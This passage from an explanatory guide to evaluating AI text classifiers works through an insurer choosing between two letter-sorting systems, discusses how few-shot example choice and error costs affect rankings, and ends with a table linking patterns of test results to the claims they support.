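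These margins account for the choice of letters but not for the choice of examples. Four examples leave at least half of the eight categories without one, so the score may depend on which categories they cover. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) notes the same problem with three examples and six categories. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025) found that the choice of example can even change whether one example beats none. The evaluator should average over several sets of examples and try more than one set of new categories before calling A the better learner in general.

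B might also catch up if it had more examples. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, models that sorted material into many categories were still improving at 128 examples.

Rankings change in this way with real models. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked five models to sort news articles into four topics. They scored each model from 0 to 1, penalising both missed articles and false alarms in each topic. With no examples in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.91 and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.84. With eight examples, Llama fell to 0.78 and GPT-4o-mini rose to 0.90. The test had only 200 articles. The researchers' first scoring program misread Llama's longer answers, but the reversal remained after they corrected it.

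### Choosing a system for each office

The home office should choose B. If it receives 10,000 letters a month, B will missort about 500 fewer than A, with a plausible range of 150 to 850.

The campaigns office should choose A if employees can label 16 examples before most of the letters arrive. Of the next 1,000 letters, A would missort about 200 and B about 360. If the office has to start without examples, it should use B until it has labelled enough to switch to A.

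If an insurer can afford only one system, the better choice depends on the share $s$ of letters that fall under new categories with 16 examples. Average accuracy is $78+2s$ per cent for A and $83-19s$ per cent for B. These are equal at $s=5/21$, so A is the better choice when more than about 24% of the letters fall under new categories.

All these choices treat every mistake as equally serious. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues that a score justifies a decision only if the decision rule also reflects real costs and benefits, is fair across groups and avoids harmful wider effects. A misfiled change of address might take a clerk one minute to fix, while a missed cancellation might cost a customer a month's premium. If most of B's mistakes were missed cancellations, the home office might do better with A.

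The insurer should then try its choices on live letters. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a legal-research case in which a benchmark and a study of real use could both be sound without supporting a conclusion drawn from them together. To connect its tests with the trial, the insurer should use the same version of each system, the same prompt and the same category definitions in both.

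It should also keep the letters, prompts and individual results, so that paired comparisons are possible and others can check its conclusions. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) tried to reconstruct past claims from 124 evaluations in a public collection, but the necessary evidence was missing for 110 of them.

### Patterns of results and the claims they permit

The same reasoning applies to other tasks. In the table, "ordinary" accuracy means accuracy on fresh cases of the usual kind.

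| Pattern of results | Likely explanations | Next test to run | Claim that the evidence permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score falls on a fresh test, but reference systems hold steady | Leaked test questions; repeated tuning against the public test | Reworded public questions; a search of the training data, if the developer allows it | The public score overstates accuracy on new cases of the same kind |
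| The score falls on a fresh test by about as much as the reference systems' scores | Harder fresh questions | Both tests with human experts | The tests found no inflation larger than the margin of error |
| Ordinary accuracy is high, but shifted accuracy is well below the prediction | Reliance on cues that do not hold elsewhere; different label definitions; a different mix of cases | A breakdown of the loss by cause; a second shifted dataset | The system is unusually fragile under this shift |
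| Shifted accuracy is close to the prediction | A loss typical of comparable systems | A comparison with the stated tolerance; other kinds of shift | The system is about as robust to this shift as its accuracy predicts |
| Accuracy is low without examples and high with them | Learning from the examples; clarification of the answer format | A prompt that states the format; arbitrary labels; other new tasks | The system reaches this accuracy on this task with this many examples |
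| Accuracy is high without examples and barely rises with them | Prior knowledge of the task; a score near its ceiling; failure to use the examples | An unfamiliar task; more examples | The system can do this task without examples, but its ability to learn is unknown |
| The average is steady, but individual answers change after rewording | Random variation between attempts; sensitivity to wording | Repeated attempts with unchanged wording | Average accuracy is stable, but single answers may not be |
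| Accuracy is low on every test | Lack of ability; refusals; a poor prompt; faulty scoring | A check of the wrong answers; better prompts; a little fine-tuning | The methods tried so far did not elicit the ability |
| Test scores are high, but results in use are poor | Messier inputs; a different interface; a stricter standard | A blind comparison with employees on the same real cases | The system does well under test conditions only |
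| Two systems differ by less than the margin of error | Chance; a small real difference | A paired comparison on more cases | The evidence does not rank the systems |
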